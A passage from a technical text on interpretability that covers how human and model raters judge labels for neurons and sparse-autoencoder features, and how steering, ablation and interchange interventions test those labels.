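Blinding means withholding facts that could bias a rater, such as how strongly a passage activates the unit. Suppose the label is "naval history" and a passage describes a fish market in a harbour. A rater who knows that the passage strongly activates the unit may decide that the harbour is enough to make the label fit. Someone looking for an intruder among five passages can't favour the feature in this way, because they don't know which passage is the intruder.

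| Hidden from the rater | Bias this removes |
|---|---|
| Whether and how strongly the passage activates the unit | Finding the concept because it ought to be there |
| The activation quantile | Judging weak firings harshly because the rater expects noise |
| Whether the unit is a neuron or a feature | Judging features kindly because of their reputation for being cleaner |
| Which method wrote the label | Favouring one's own method |
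| Whether the label belongs to the unit | Stretching a label to fit because it is presumably right |

Raters can often guess the facts that blinding is meant to hide. If ten passages from the weakest decile appear in a row, a rater may notice, so the order should mix deciles and units. The wording of a label can also reveal which method produced it, since some methods pick a word from a fixed list and others generate long phrases. Marks around the activating tokens show that the unit fires there, so a test that uses marks should also include some around tokens where the unit doesn't fire, as in fuzzing.

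### A minimal protocol

A small study could use 20 units with 20 passages each. Each unit fires on ten of its passages, one from each activation decile, and doesn't fire on the other ten, half of which are hard negatives. Each passage appears twice, once with the unit's own label and once with another unit's label as a decoy. Before rating begins, the researcher writes down what each label includes and excludes. Three raters then work separately through the 800 pairs in random order, answering yes or no to whether the passage contains the labelled concept. At ten seconds per answer, each rater would need a little over two hours.

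The decoys measure how readily raters say yes. Suppose they say yes to 75% of firing passages with the unit's own label and to 30% with a decoy. If the decoy concepts are really absent and the raters never miss a concept that is present, the label's specificity $s$ satisfies

$$0.75 = s + 0.30\,(1 - s)$$

which gives 0.64 instead of 0.75. Decoys from unrelated units mostly catch careless raters. A decoy from a similar unit is a better test of whether raters stretch labels, but the researcher then has to check that its concept is really absent.

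Agreement between raters also needs a correction for chance. Two raters who each say yes to a random 10% of passages would agree on 82% of them, mostly by both saying no. Kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

If these raters agreed on 90% of passages, kappa would be 0.08 divided by 0.18, or 0.44. A version called Fleiss's kappa handles three or more raters.

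In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) paid online workers to judge labels for neurons in image models. In a validation study with fairly clear concepts, the workers' kappa was 0.395. Three of the researchers rated some of the same material and reached 0.774, so carelessness probably caused much of the workers' disagreement. In the main study, where automated methods had written the labels, the workers' kappa was only 0.27 for one model and 0.19 for the other. Some of those labels, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", were impossible to apply. Calculating kappa separately for each label would help identify such cases.

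Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* warns that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few to capture natural disagreement. But with a fixed budget, adding raters per passage means rating fewer passages. In the validation study, using fewer raters on more images worked best for small budgets, and adding raters became worthwhile only as the budget grew. This applies to estimating a label's score, but a researcher who wants to know whether people understand a label in the same way needs more raters.

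### The rating in "Towards Monosemanticity"

Bricken and colleagues carried out an early human rating that covered the whole activation range. They thought their previous work had relied too much on the strongest examples. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons in their one-layer model. Each unit had 11 intervals of equal width, of which he rated between two and three on average.

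He first formed an interpretation of the unit from its activations in all the intervals and from the tokens it made more likely. He then gave points for five things:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| Do the activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| Do the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those don't fit, are the effects on the ones that do clearly separate in size? | 0–1 |
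| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The points add up to 15, but the fourth question gives a point only if some of the promoted tokens don't fit, so the practical maximum is 14. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than those with weaker ones.

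Bricken and colleagues call the rater a "blinded annotator", which presumably means that he didn't know whether each unit was a feature or a neuron. He did see activation strengths, because the rubric required him to look at them, and he wrote the interpretations himself. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since someone who has studied both kinds of unit would probably guess that one responding to academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text is a neuron.

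Even so, a difference of 12 points is much larger than a little favouritism would produce, and the features also did better in automated scoring. The individual scores are less reliable. There was only one rater, so agreement can't be measured, and up to six points depend on how confident and specific the rater considered his own interpretation. The rubric is also better suited to comparing kinds of unit than to validating a label, since a label that correctly described a feature's inputs could lose points over its outputs. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out that direct human comparisons of neurons and dictionary features are still limited.

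### Checking automated scores against people

Researchers can also use human ratings to check an automated score. For example, they might ask people to rate how well each of 80 labels fits about nine passages, and find that the ratings correlate at 0.7 with the labels' fuzzing scores and at 0.6 with their detection scores.

These results wouldn't be enough to show that fuzzing is closer than detection to human judgement. With 80 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.57 to 0.80 for fuzzing and from about 0.44 to 0.72 for detection. The human scores are also noisy, because nine passages give only a rough estimate of how well a label fits. If 60% of the variation in human scores reflected real differences between labels, even a perfect automated score would have an expected correlation of only 0.77 with them, so a correlation of 0.7 would be close to the expected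 maximum.

The meaning of such a correlation also depends on what the raters know. If raters can see which tokens activate the feature, their task is close to fuzzing, which would tend to raise the correlation with fuzzing scores. Raters who know that every passage activates the feature may be too generous, and would have no chance to notice that the label is too broad.

### Choosing which inputs people see

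In most human studies of image models, raters see only the images that activate a neuron most strongly. *Beyond Top Activations* aims to estimate the correlation between a label and a neuron over all 50,000 images in a dataset, a metric that passed both NeuronEval tests. Having people label every image would cost too much, and a small random sample contains too few examples of a rare concept. If 50 of the images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 has about a one-in-six chance of including any of them.

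The researchers again used importance sampling, which draws the most useful images more often and gives each of them less weight. Let $\bar a_i$ be the neuron's activation on image $i$ after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and let $\bar c_i$ be the presence of the concept, rescaled in the same way. The correlation is the average of the products $h_i = \bar a_i \bar c_i$. With $N$ images, each has the same probability $p_i = 1/N$ in a uniform sample, so

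$$\rho = \sum_i p_i h_i = \sum_i q_i \left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\, h_i\right)$$

The second sum holds for any probabilities $q_i$ that are above zero wherever $h_i$ is nonzero. The researcher can therefore draw images with probabilities $q_i$, multiply each product by $p_i/q_i$, and expect the same average as before. What changes is the variance of each draw:

$$\sum_i \frac{(p_i h_i)^2}{q_i} - \rho^2$$

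Only the first term depends on $q_i$. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so this term is at least $\left(\sum_i p_i |h_i|\right)^2$. It reaches that minimum when $q_i$ is proportional to $p_i|h_i|$. Since $p_i$ is the same for every image, the best strategy is to draw each image in proportion to the size of its contribution to the correlation. The largest contributions come mostly from images that contain the concept and strongly activate the neuron.

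Since $h_i$ depends on concept labels that the raters haven't provided yet, the researchers substitute SigLIP's guesses and mix the resulting probabilities with uniform ones:

$$q_i = 0.8\, q_i^{\text{SigLIP}} + 0.2\, p_i$$

The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection, including those where SigLIP missed the concept. It also keeps every weight $p_i/q_i$ at or below 5, so one unexpected image can't dominate the estimate.

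As a simplified example, suppose SigLIP's share of the probability falls equally on 1,000 images, including all 50 that contain the concept. Each of the 1,000 is then about 40 times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample. A sample of 180 would include about seven images with the concept, compared with 0.18 on average in a uniform sample. Each of the seven counts for about one fortieth, so their total weight is about 0.18, which matches the uniform average.

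Overall, this method needed about one-thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling for the same accuracy. Bricken and colleagues had used a similar correction in their automated scoring of text. They drew half of their test passages from across a feature's activation range, then weighted the results to correct for oversampling passages where the feature fired.

How much guided sampling reduces the rating work depends on how well the guide model recognises the concept. For the roughly half of neurons whose concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly, guided sampling reduced the average relative error with 180 images from 68% to 9%. Where SigLIP performed near chance, the error hardly changed, from 27.1% to 26.8%. The method therefore helps most where a model could nearly do the rating itself, and would help much less with a label that only a specialist could apply.

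### Combining unreliable answers

Online workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time in the validation study, which covered ten neurons with nine raters per image. At that error rate, a majority vote among three workers is unreliable for rare concepts. If 5% of the images contain the concept and the workers' errors are independent, about three quarters of the images that most workers label yes don't contain it.

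The researchers instead calculate the probability that the concept is present given the votes. If $\alpha$ of $m$ raters say yes, each rater's error rate is $\eta$, and the probability before any votes is $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{2\alpha - m}$$

Each yes multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each no divides them by the same amount. The starting probability, called the prior, can be a fixed value such as 5% or SigLIP's estimate for that image. These are the results for three raters:

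| Yes votes | Majority vote | Probability with a 5% prior | Probability with a 90% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | present | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 2 | present | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 1 | absent | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0 | absent | 0.00 | 0.19 |

When SigLIP gives a 90% probability that the concept is present, this can outweigh the judgements of two of the three raters. This makes good use of a reliable model, but the result is no longer a purely human judgement. The formula also assumes that every image is equally easy to misjudge, whereas all three raters might misjudge a confusing image. Allowing the error rate to vary between images and concepts didn't improve the results.

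The Bayesian method needed about a third as many ratings per image, and together the two methods reduced the cost by a factor of about 40. The main study therefore cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. Three workers rated 180 images for each of 1,000 neuron-label pairs, at $2.16 per pair. Oikarinen and colleagues had estimated a larger saving in 2025, but that estimate used a lower error rate, measured on only five neurons.

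At this budget, the expected error for one label is still 20–25% of its correlation. The estimates are accurate enough to compare averages over 100 neurons, but not to choose between two similar labels for the same neuron.

### Which labelling methods came first

The study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Linear Explanations is the weighted-concept method of Oikarinen and Weng, limited here to one concept per neuron. CLIP-Dissect also uses a model that matches images with words, while INVERT chooses from existing annotations. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA have language models write the labels, and MAIA's can run experiments of its own. These are the average correlations, first with a fixed 5% prior and then with SigLIP's estimates as the prior:

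| Method | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, fixed | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers think this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole activation range. The two methods based on language models focus on the highest-activating images, which tends to make their labels too specific. Their labels also varied more in quality.

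The size of the lead is harder to judge because SigLIP helped write the Linear Explanations labels, choose the images and, in two of the columns, set the prior. With the fixed prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.06 and 0.43). A separate test without raters gave some support to the ranking. The researchers used each method's labels to find neurons that could recognise categories from other datasets. The neurons found with Linear Explanations were the best classifiers on all three datasets, though on one the lead over CLIP-Dissect was only 0.001.

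All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Some ViT-B-16 neurons scored much higher, including one that seems to respond only to mountain goats and ibex. The ranking may also differ for sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers expect language-model methods to do better on those, because a feature with a single meaning is easier to describe from its strongest examples.

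### People or models as raters

People are poor judges of labels they lack the knowledge to apply. An online worker can recognise a lizard, but may not know whether a line of code contains an error or a sentence describes a particular disease. A crowdsourced study can therefore favour simple labels over more accurate technical ones. *Explanations that Transfer* avoided this problem by using medical experts in its study of medical search, but few researchers could afford experts for thousands of features.

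Even expert raters can't judge some labels from the text alone. A language model often splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, and Bricken and colleagues found that their main Arabic feature fires only on the second token, while another feature fires on the first. A person reading the text sees one letter, so a rater needs the token boundaries to judge a label that describes this difference. With abstract labels, two careful people can disagree about whether a passage is "formal or descriptive", and adding more raters would measure their disagreement without showing who is right.

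Models can judge far more passages than people can, and it is easy to withhold information from them. In the image study, SigLIP alone gave only about 15% more error than the human study. It was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label, so human raters were worth paying for only with a larger budget or in combination with the model. The concepts in that comparison were fairly clear ones from ImageNet, which SigLIP recognises well, and a model would probably do worse on subtler ones. A model may also make the same mistake as the explainer that wrote the label, and a person is more likely to notice it.

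Researchers often validate an automated score by showing that it agrees with human ratings. This works only if the people rated examples that could expose the label's important errors. Suppose one label fits every firing in the top decile but only 40% of all firings, and another fits 95% of the top decile and 90% of all firings. A person and a model that both rated the labels on only the top decile would agree that the first is better, and both would be wrong about the feature as a whole. Across hundreds of features, their scores could correlate almost perfectly without measuring how well the labels fit weak firings.

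EleutherAI found that language models write labels similar to people's, but a person and a model reading the same passages can easily overlook the same thing. The validation study for *Beyond Top Activations* used a stronger test, comparing workers' estimates with correlations calculated from ImageNet's annotations for the whole dataset. For text, researchers could do something similar with concepts that a simple program can identify, such as Arabic script, and check both people and models against the program's answers at every activation level.

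## Intervention scoring

One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b makes the model write words related to reputation. Paulo and colleagues could describe that effect in one word, but they found no simple description of the text that activates the feature. It fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next, which happens in many different sentences. Its detection score was 0.6, not much better than guessing. Detection compares a label with the feature's activations, so it doesn't measure how well the label describes the feature's effect on the output. Intervention scoring changes the activation and compares the label with what the model then writes.

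An input label describes what makes a unit fire, and an output label describes how its firing changes the output. One can be right while the other is wrong. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and makes the model more likely to produce words about war. "Business competition" is a good input label but doesn't predict the effect of steering, while "war" predicts that effect but not what makes the feature fire. Together, the labels suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

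Paulo and colleagues call a feature an output feature if its effect on the output is easy to describe, as with the Pythia feature that promotes female pronouns. They argue that input labels for such features may become harder to write as models grow more capable.

Such features don't seem to be rare. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and judged that seven were output features whose automatic labels described only their inputs. A researcher labelled one of these as anticipating a next word related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, while an automatic label describing the inputs scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne also gave their automated labelling agent a steering tool, but the agent rarely used it because steering results don't raise detection or fuzzing scores.

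### Clamping, ablation and interchange

Clamping sets a feature's activation to a chosen value, $\alpha$, while the model runs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, spell out the calculation. The autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ never matches the model's numbers $x$ exactly, so the researcher first records the error, $x - \hat{x}$. They then replace the feature's activation with $\alpha$, run the decoder, and add the error back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out:

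$$x' = x + \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

If the feature's activation is 2 and the researcher clamps it to 20, the model's activation vector $x$ changes by 18 times the feature's direction. Without the error term, replacing $x$ with its reconstruction would also change the output, and the researcher might attribute that change to the feature.

Ablation is the same operation with $\alpha = 0$. It removes the feature's contribution, so it can test the feature only where the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and ablated every active feature in turn. The two features that most increased the likelihood of "sad" relative to "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The features with the highest average activation were less informative. For example, one fired on "be" in phrases like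 "want to be".

Each ablation requires a separate run of the model, so researchers often use an estimate called attribution, which takes less compute. They multiply the feature's activation by the output's sensitivity to a small movement along the feature's direction. In the case studies of Templeton and colleagues, attribution and ablation had a correlation of 0.8.

In an interchange intervention, $\alpha$ is the value that the unit takes on a different input. Suppose a neuron is labeled "years". The researcher records its activation on "The year after 2000 is" and inserts that value while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year through to the output, the model should answer 2001. This test is more demanding than clamping because the researcher predicts a particular answer and uses only values that the model produces.

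### The Golden Gate Bridge and code-error features

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping the transit feature to five times its maximum made Claude mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

Templeton and colleagues also steered the code-error feature, which had fired on misspelt variable names in several programming languages. When they gave Claude a correct Python function for adding two numbers and clamped the feature to three times its maximum, Claude invented an error message. They then misspelt a variable in the function and clamped the feature to minus five times its maximum. Claude ignored the mistake and gave the answer that the correct code would have produced. When the prompt also included the marker for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function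 without the mistake, though they warn that this depended on the details of the prompt. In a similar experiment, they clamped a feature for addition to five times its maximum, and Claude claimed that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3.

The labels for the bridge and transit features were based only on text where the features fired, and neither feature was active in the prompts used for steering. Using the labels to predict the steered output was therefore a new test, which could have failed. But these are the same hand-picked features as in the specificity ratings, and each was steered on only one or two prompts, so the demonstrations show only that some input labels also predict effects on output. Estimating how many do would require scoring a random sample of features.

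### Deriving the intervention score

If a label describes what steering does, it should seem more fitting after reading steered text than after reading ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues measure this with a language model's probability for the words of the label. Write $z$ for the label, $i$ for a steered continuation of the prompt $x$, and $g$ for an ordinary one. The intervention score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_i \log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_g \log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

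As in surprisal scoring, the subtraction removes a general difference in probability, here between labels instead of passages. Bayes' rule shows how. For any text $t$,

$$\log p(z \mid t) = \log p(z) + \log \frac{p(t \mid z)}{p(t)}$$

The first term on the right is the label's general probability, which is the same for both texts and cancels out. The score therefore measures how much more the label helps to predict the steered text than the ordinary text. This interpretation is approximate because a language model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule only roughly. Suppose the label "Asia" has an average log-probability of −7 after ordinary text and −4 after steered text. The score is 3, so steering makes the label about 20 times as probable.

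For each feature, Paulo and colleagues took 40 passages that activate it, spread evenly over five activation bands, and cut each one off at the first token where the feature fires. The explainer received ten of these passages, along with the tokens that steering made more likely, and wrote an output label. Gemma continued the other 30 by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with steering, which added a multiple of the feature's direction at every step. The scorer, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, then calculated how likely the label was to complete a sentence saying that the passage contained an "amplified amount of" something.

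### Why the strength has to be fixed

Steering a model strongly enough along almost any direction can make it repeat the same few tokens after every prompt. That effect would be easy to label even if the direction meant nothing. Clamping every feature to the same multiple of its maximum activation wouldn't solve this, because a multiple that barely affects the output for one feature may overwhelm it for another.

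Paulo and colleagues therefore fix how much the steering changes the model's next-token predictions. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_v p(v \mid x)\, \log \frac{p(v \mid x)}{p_I(v \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $p$ and $p_I$ are the model's probabilities for each possible next token $v$, without and with steering. If steering raises the probability of "bridge" from 1% to 20% and lowers the others in proportion, the divergence is 0.18. If it raises "bridge" to 90%, the divergence is 2.2. A search adjusts the steering for each feature until the average divergence is within about 10% of a chosen target. Features with the same divergence change the predictions by the same amount, so differences in their scores mainly reflect how well each label describes the change.

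In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b, real features had higher intervention scores than features from an autoencoder with random weights, especially under stronger steering. The explainer's labels also scored higher than the same labels shuffled among the features. Scores rose in later layers, which are closer to the output. Even there, random features had effects that were hard to label, so the score measures more than the strength of the intervention.

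Paulo and colleagues gave each feature two labels, one written from its inputs and one written from its effects. They scored the input label by fuzzing, which tests whether it picks out the right tokens, and the effect label by intervention. The two scores had a slight negative correlation, so features whose inputs are hard to describe tend, slightly, to have effects that are easier to describe. This does not show that good input labels predict effects badly, because the intervention scores were for the effect labels. There was little correlation in early layers, where all the intervention scores were low, or, for unclear reasons, in layer 41.

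The score doesn't penalise an incomplete label. If steering made the model write about Asia and also switch to rhyming verse, the label "Asia" could still get a high score. The test is also fairly close to the evidence behind the label, because the explainer read which tokens became more likely and the scorer then read text in which they had. A high score shows that the effect is consistent enough to describe, but the feature might do something else at strengths that occur naturally.

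### Interchange interventions on GPT-2

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used interchange interventions to test OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. The researchers grouped similar labels into concepts and wrote two tasks for each concept, using only inputs that the model completed correctly. These are some of the tasks:

| Concept in the label | Share of all labels | Example | Correct continuation |
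|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" | 3.2 |
| Locations | 4% | "The capital of Canada is" | Ottawa |
| Names of people | 1% | "Alice didn't come because" | she |
| Plurals | 0.1% | "The cats ran away because" | they |

For each task, they formed 256 pairs of inputs, copied neuron values from the model's run on one input into its run on the other, and counted how often the output changed to match the output for the first input. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough, so they swapped from 1% to 100% of a layer's neurons at once, starting with those whose labels most confidently named the concept. For comparison, they also chose neurons at random and by how well the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test inputs.

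On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than chance, but still far worse than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So the layer did contain neurons that carried the concept, but the labels were of little use for finding them. Choosing neurons by activation has an advantage because it uses the test inputs, but this doesn't explain why the labels did no better than chance on most tasks.

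The researchers suggest that single neurons may be the wrong unit to intervene on. If hundreds of neurons together encode the year, changing one leaves the others with the old value, and the output stays the same even if the neuron's label is correct. In the middle and later layers, swapping every neuron in one layer wasn't enough to change the output, and the researchers had to swap several consecutive layers. This is a good reason not to reject a label just because changing one neuron has no effect. It is less convincing as a defence of these particular labels, because large groups of neurons chosen by label also did no better than random groups.

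Many of OpenAI's labels had also failed to predict when the neurons fired. They may therefore have failed to predict the neurons' effects because they were inaccurate input labels, in which case the result is only weak evidence about accurate ones. Repeating the experiment on sparse-autoencoder features with well-tested input labels would help to show whether accurate input labels predict effects.

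### Writing labels from effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to label a feature by its effect. Vocabulary projection takes the feature's direction $d$ and applies the last step that the model uses to turn its internal numbers into predictions:

$$w = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

The LayerNorm function rescales the direction, and the matrix $W_U$ converts it into one number for each token in the model's vocabulary. A high number means the feature directly promotes that token. The explainer writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens, without any text from a corpus. The second method, TokenChange, clamps the feature on 32 random passages and records which tokens' logits (their scores before the model converts them into probabilities) change most.

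To test a label, they had the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four steering strengths, again controlled by KL divergence. They did the same for two randomly chosen features. A judge model read the label and the three sets of texts, then picked the set that matched. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B features trained on the activations passed between layers. The last column is an estimate that assumes the judge either recognises the right set or guesses.

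| Label written from | Judge correct | Recognised, after removing guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 49.2% | 24% |
| Vocabulary projection | 56.5% | 35% |
| TokenChange | 54.9% | 32% |

Output labels did better, but they described a recognisable effect for only about a third of the features. Combining all three kinds of evidence raised the judge's accuracy to about 66%, which corresponds to recognising the effects of about half the features. For features trained on the output of feed-forward layers, even the best methods reached only 45% to 50%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also had a model write sentences from each label and checked whether they activated the feature more than neutral sentences did. Labels written from top-activating examples usually beat the output labels on this test.

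In a manual comparison of 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, the input and output labels were similar for 41%. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, such as business competition and war, and for 13% there was no clear connection. The output label was therefore about something else for more than a third of these features.

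Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features with no known activating text and built prompts from their output labels and promoted tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the features trained on the residual stream, but only 9% of those trained on feed-forward outputs. About three quarters of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and one token, so many of these features may still not activate on ordinary text.

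Vocabulary-based methods can't easily describe a feature that represents something other than a word, such as a position in a passage. Vocabulary projection also skips the layers between the feature and the output, and it works less well in early layers.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the same projection to find features that promote a coherent group of tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met thresholds that they set by inspection. They then ablated 100 such features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the prompt that activated it most strongly. The median change in the predicted token's logit ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of matched size without a coherent group of tokens. The tested feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. These effects are substantial,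 since a fall of 0.8 more than halves a token's odds. But the test used only each feature's strongest prompt, so it did not check whether the same labels describe weaker activations.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that input labels can predict effects well if researchers choose them carefully. Using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, they labeled a feature with a user-added tag, such as "baseball", if the feature fired often in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They tested the labels on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model rates steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. On several Stack Exchange forums, the features performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, and much better than features with Neuronpedia's automatic labels, though asking the model to include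 the topic still worked better.

Their method also kept only features that seemed to have a strong effect on the output. Removing this filter lowered performance only modestly, so most of the success came from matching inputs. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the 50 best matches from each forum, and their labels were mostly topics. A feature that fires on posts about baseball may well promote words about baseball, but a feature for a grammatical context has no obvious set of words to promote. Their result probably applies to clear topic features, and the lower success rate that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found is a better guide to features chosen at random.

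### Steering outside the natural range

Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum puts it in a state that no text in the sample produced. Clamping it to a negative value is even further from normal operation, because ReLU activations are never negative. The resulting behaviour might not occur at any natural activation strength.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows how much the effect of steering can depend on its strength. One feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as a chatbot's explanation that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Adding 500 times the feature's direction made the model adopt the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of the answers were fully coherent. At 1,000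 times, the disclaimers disappeared. These additions were very large, since the model's activation vectors at that layer had an average length of about 1,577 on the prompts and 840 on its answers.

A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Steering it in the negative direction replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text remained coherent. A researcher who tried only one strength could have confirmed or rejected either label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend testing a range of strengths. Including values from the feature's own activation quantiles would also help, so that at least part of the test covers what the feature does in ordinary text.

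### Broken text and missing effects

Strong steering often produces gibberish, and a judge looking for the labelled concept may accept a repeated phrase as a success. Standard checks for loops and text length can miss this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found conditions where these checks flagged no broken text, even though word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. Fixing the KL divergence limits the size of the change but doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of its three ratings, so text that scores 0 for fluency scores 0 overall, however often it mentions the concept. Even with these precautions, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of "controlled" damage to the model.

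Ablation keeps activations closer to their natural range, but a lack of effect is hard to interpret. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three Qwen features that they could suppress one at a time without harming the model's recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, the model wrote sentences with placeholders where the content should have been. Someone who only tested the features separately would have concluded that none mattered to these tasks.

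A feature can also have a real effect that varies between prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature of Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. If "promotes words about reputation" were a complete description of a feature, removing that feature should lower roughly the same logits each time. Few features were this consistent in any of the three types of autoencoder they tested. Features associated with facts about cities often had effects that shared some structure, though usually across several directions. Features that were active when the model copied or applied a rule from its prompt mostly had effects with no compact pattern.

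A copying feature, which helps the model repeat whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared, will promote "enlarged" in one prompt and "Tuesday" in another. A list of its promoted tokens would look random even if the label "copies the earlier continuation" were exactly right. An output label therefore sometimes has to name an operation, and the test has to vary the prompt so that the operation predicts a different word each time.

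### Effects of similar directions

The size of the intervention alone can't explain the placeholder text in Qwen. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether other directions would have the same effect by comparing joint suppression with random directions that distorted the model's internal values by the same amount. A strict test for placeholders flagged 7 of 72 texts (9.7%) under joint suppression and 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) under random steering. The random directions did reduce the variety of words by about a third, so they aren't equivalent to no steering.

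A random direction is an easy control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the feature. The Golden Gate Bridge feature has much closer neighbours, including features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.8, adding ten units of one also moves the activations eight units along the other. Steering either feature might then make the model talk about San Francisco, and "San Francisco landmarks" would seem correct as an output label for both.

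A stricter version of the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues would replace the two random features with the target's nearest neighbours, at the same KL divergence. A judge given the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" would have to tell the bridge feature's texts from those of the Alcatraz and Presidio features. If the judge couldn't, the label might correctly describe a region of similar directions without identifying what distinguishes this feature.

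## Baselines and repeatability

Comparing a feature with its nearest neighbours sets a harder baseline than chance. Scores based on activations need similar comparisons. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label if a simple rule can score 0.97 without the label, even though guessing would score only 0.50.

### Scoring without the label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen analyzed 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of GPT-2. The language model scorers had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counts the marked tokens in each passage reached 0.969.

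The rule gives the answer yes unless a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software puts in silent passages. It works because the software marks firing and silent passages differently. In a firing passage, it marks only the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In a silent passage, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average firing passage, including weakly active ones, rounded up. Silent passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 for firing passages.

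Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with a public copy of the software, which may differ from Neuronpedia's version. The rule also has an unfair advantage because it is given the silent passages' mark count in advance. A second version uses only the marks, and returns yes for any passage with fewer marks than the highest count in the run. On 500 new GPT-2 features, this version scored 0.902, while the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs from Gemma 2 2B, the difference was too uncertain to show which scored higher.

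The best possible score for such a rule depends only on how much the two kinds of passage differ in their marks. If $P_+(S)$ and $P_-(S)$ are the shares of firing and silent passages with $S$ marks, no rule that uses only the count can have a balanced accuracy above

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_S \big|P_+(S) - P_-(S)\big|\right)$$

Suppose 60% of firing passages have one mark and 40% have two, while 20% of silent passages have two marks and 80% have four. The absolute differences between the two distributions add up to 1.6, so the limit is 0.90. If the distributions were identical, every such rule would score 0.50.

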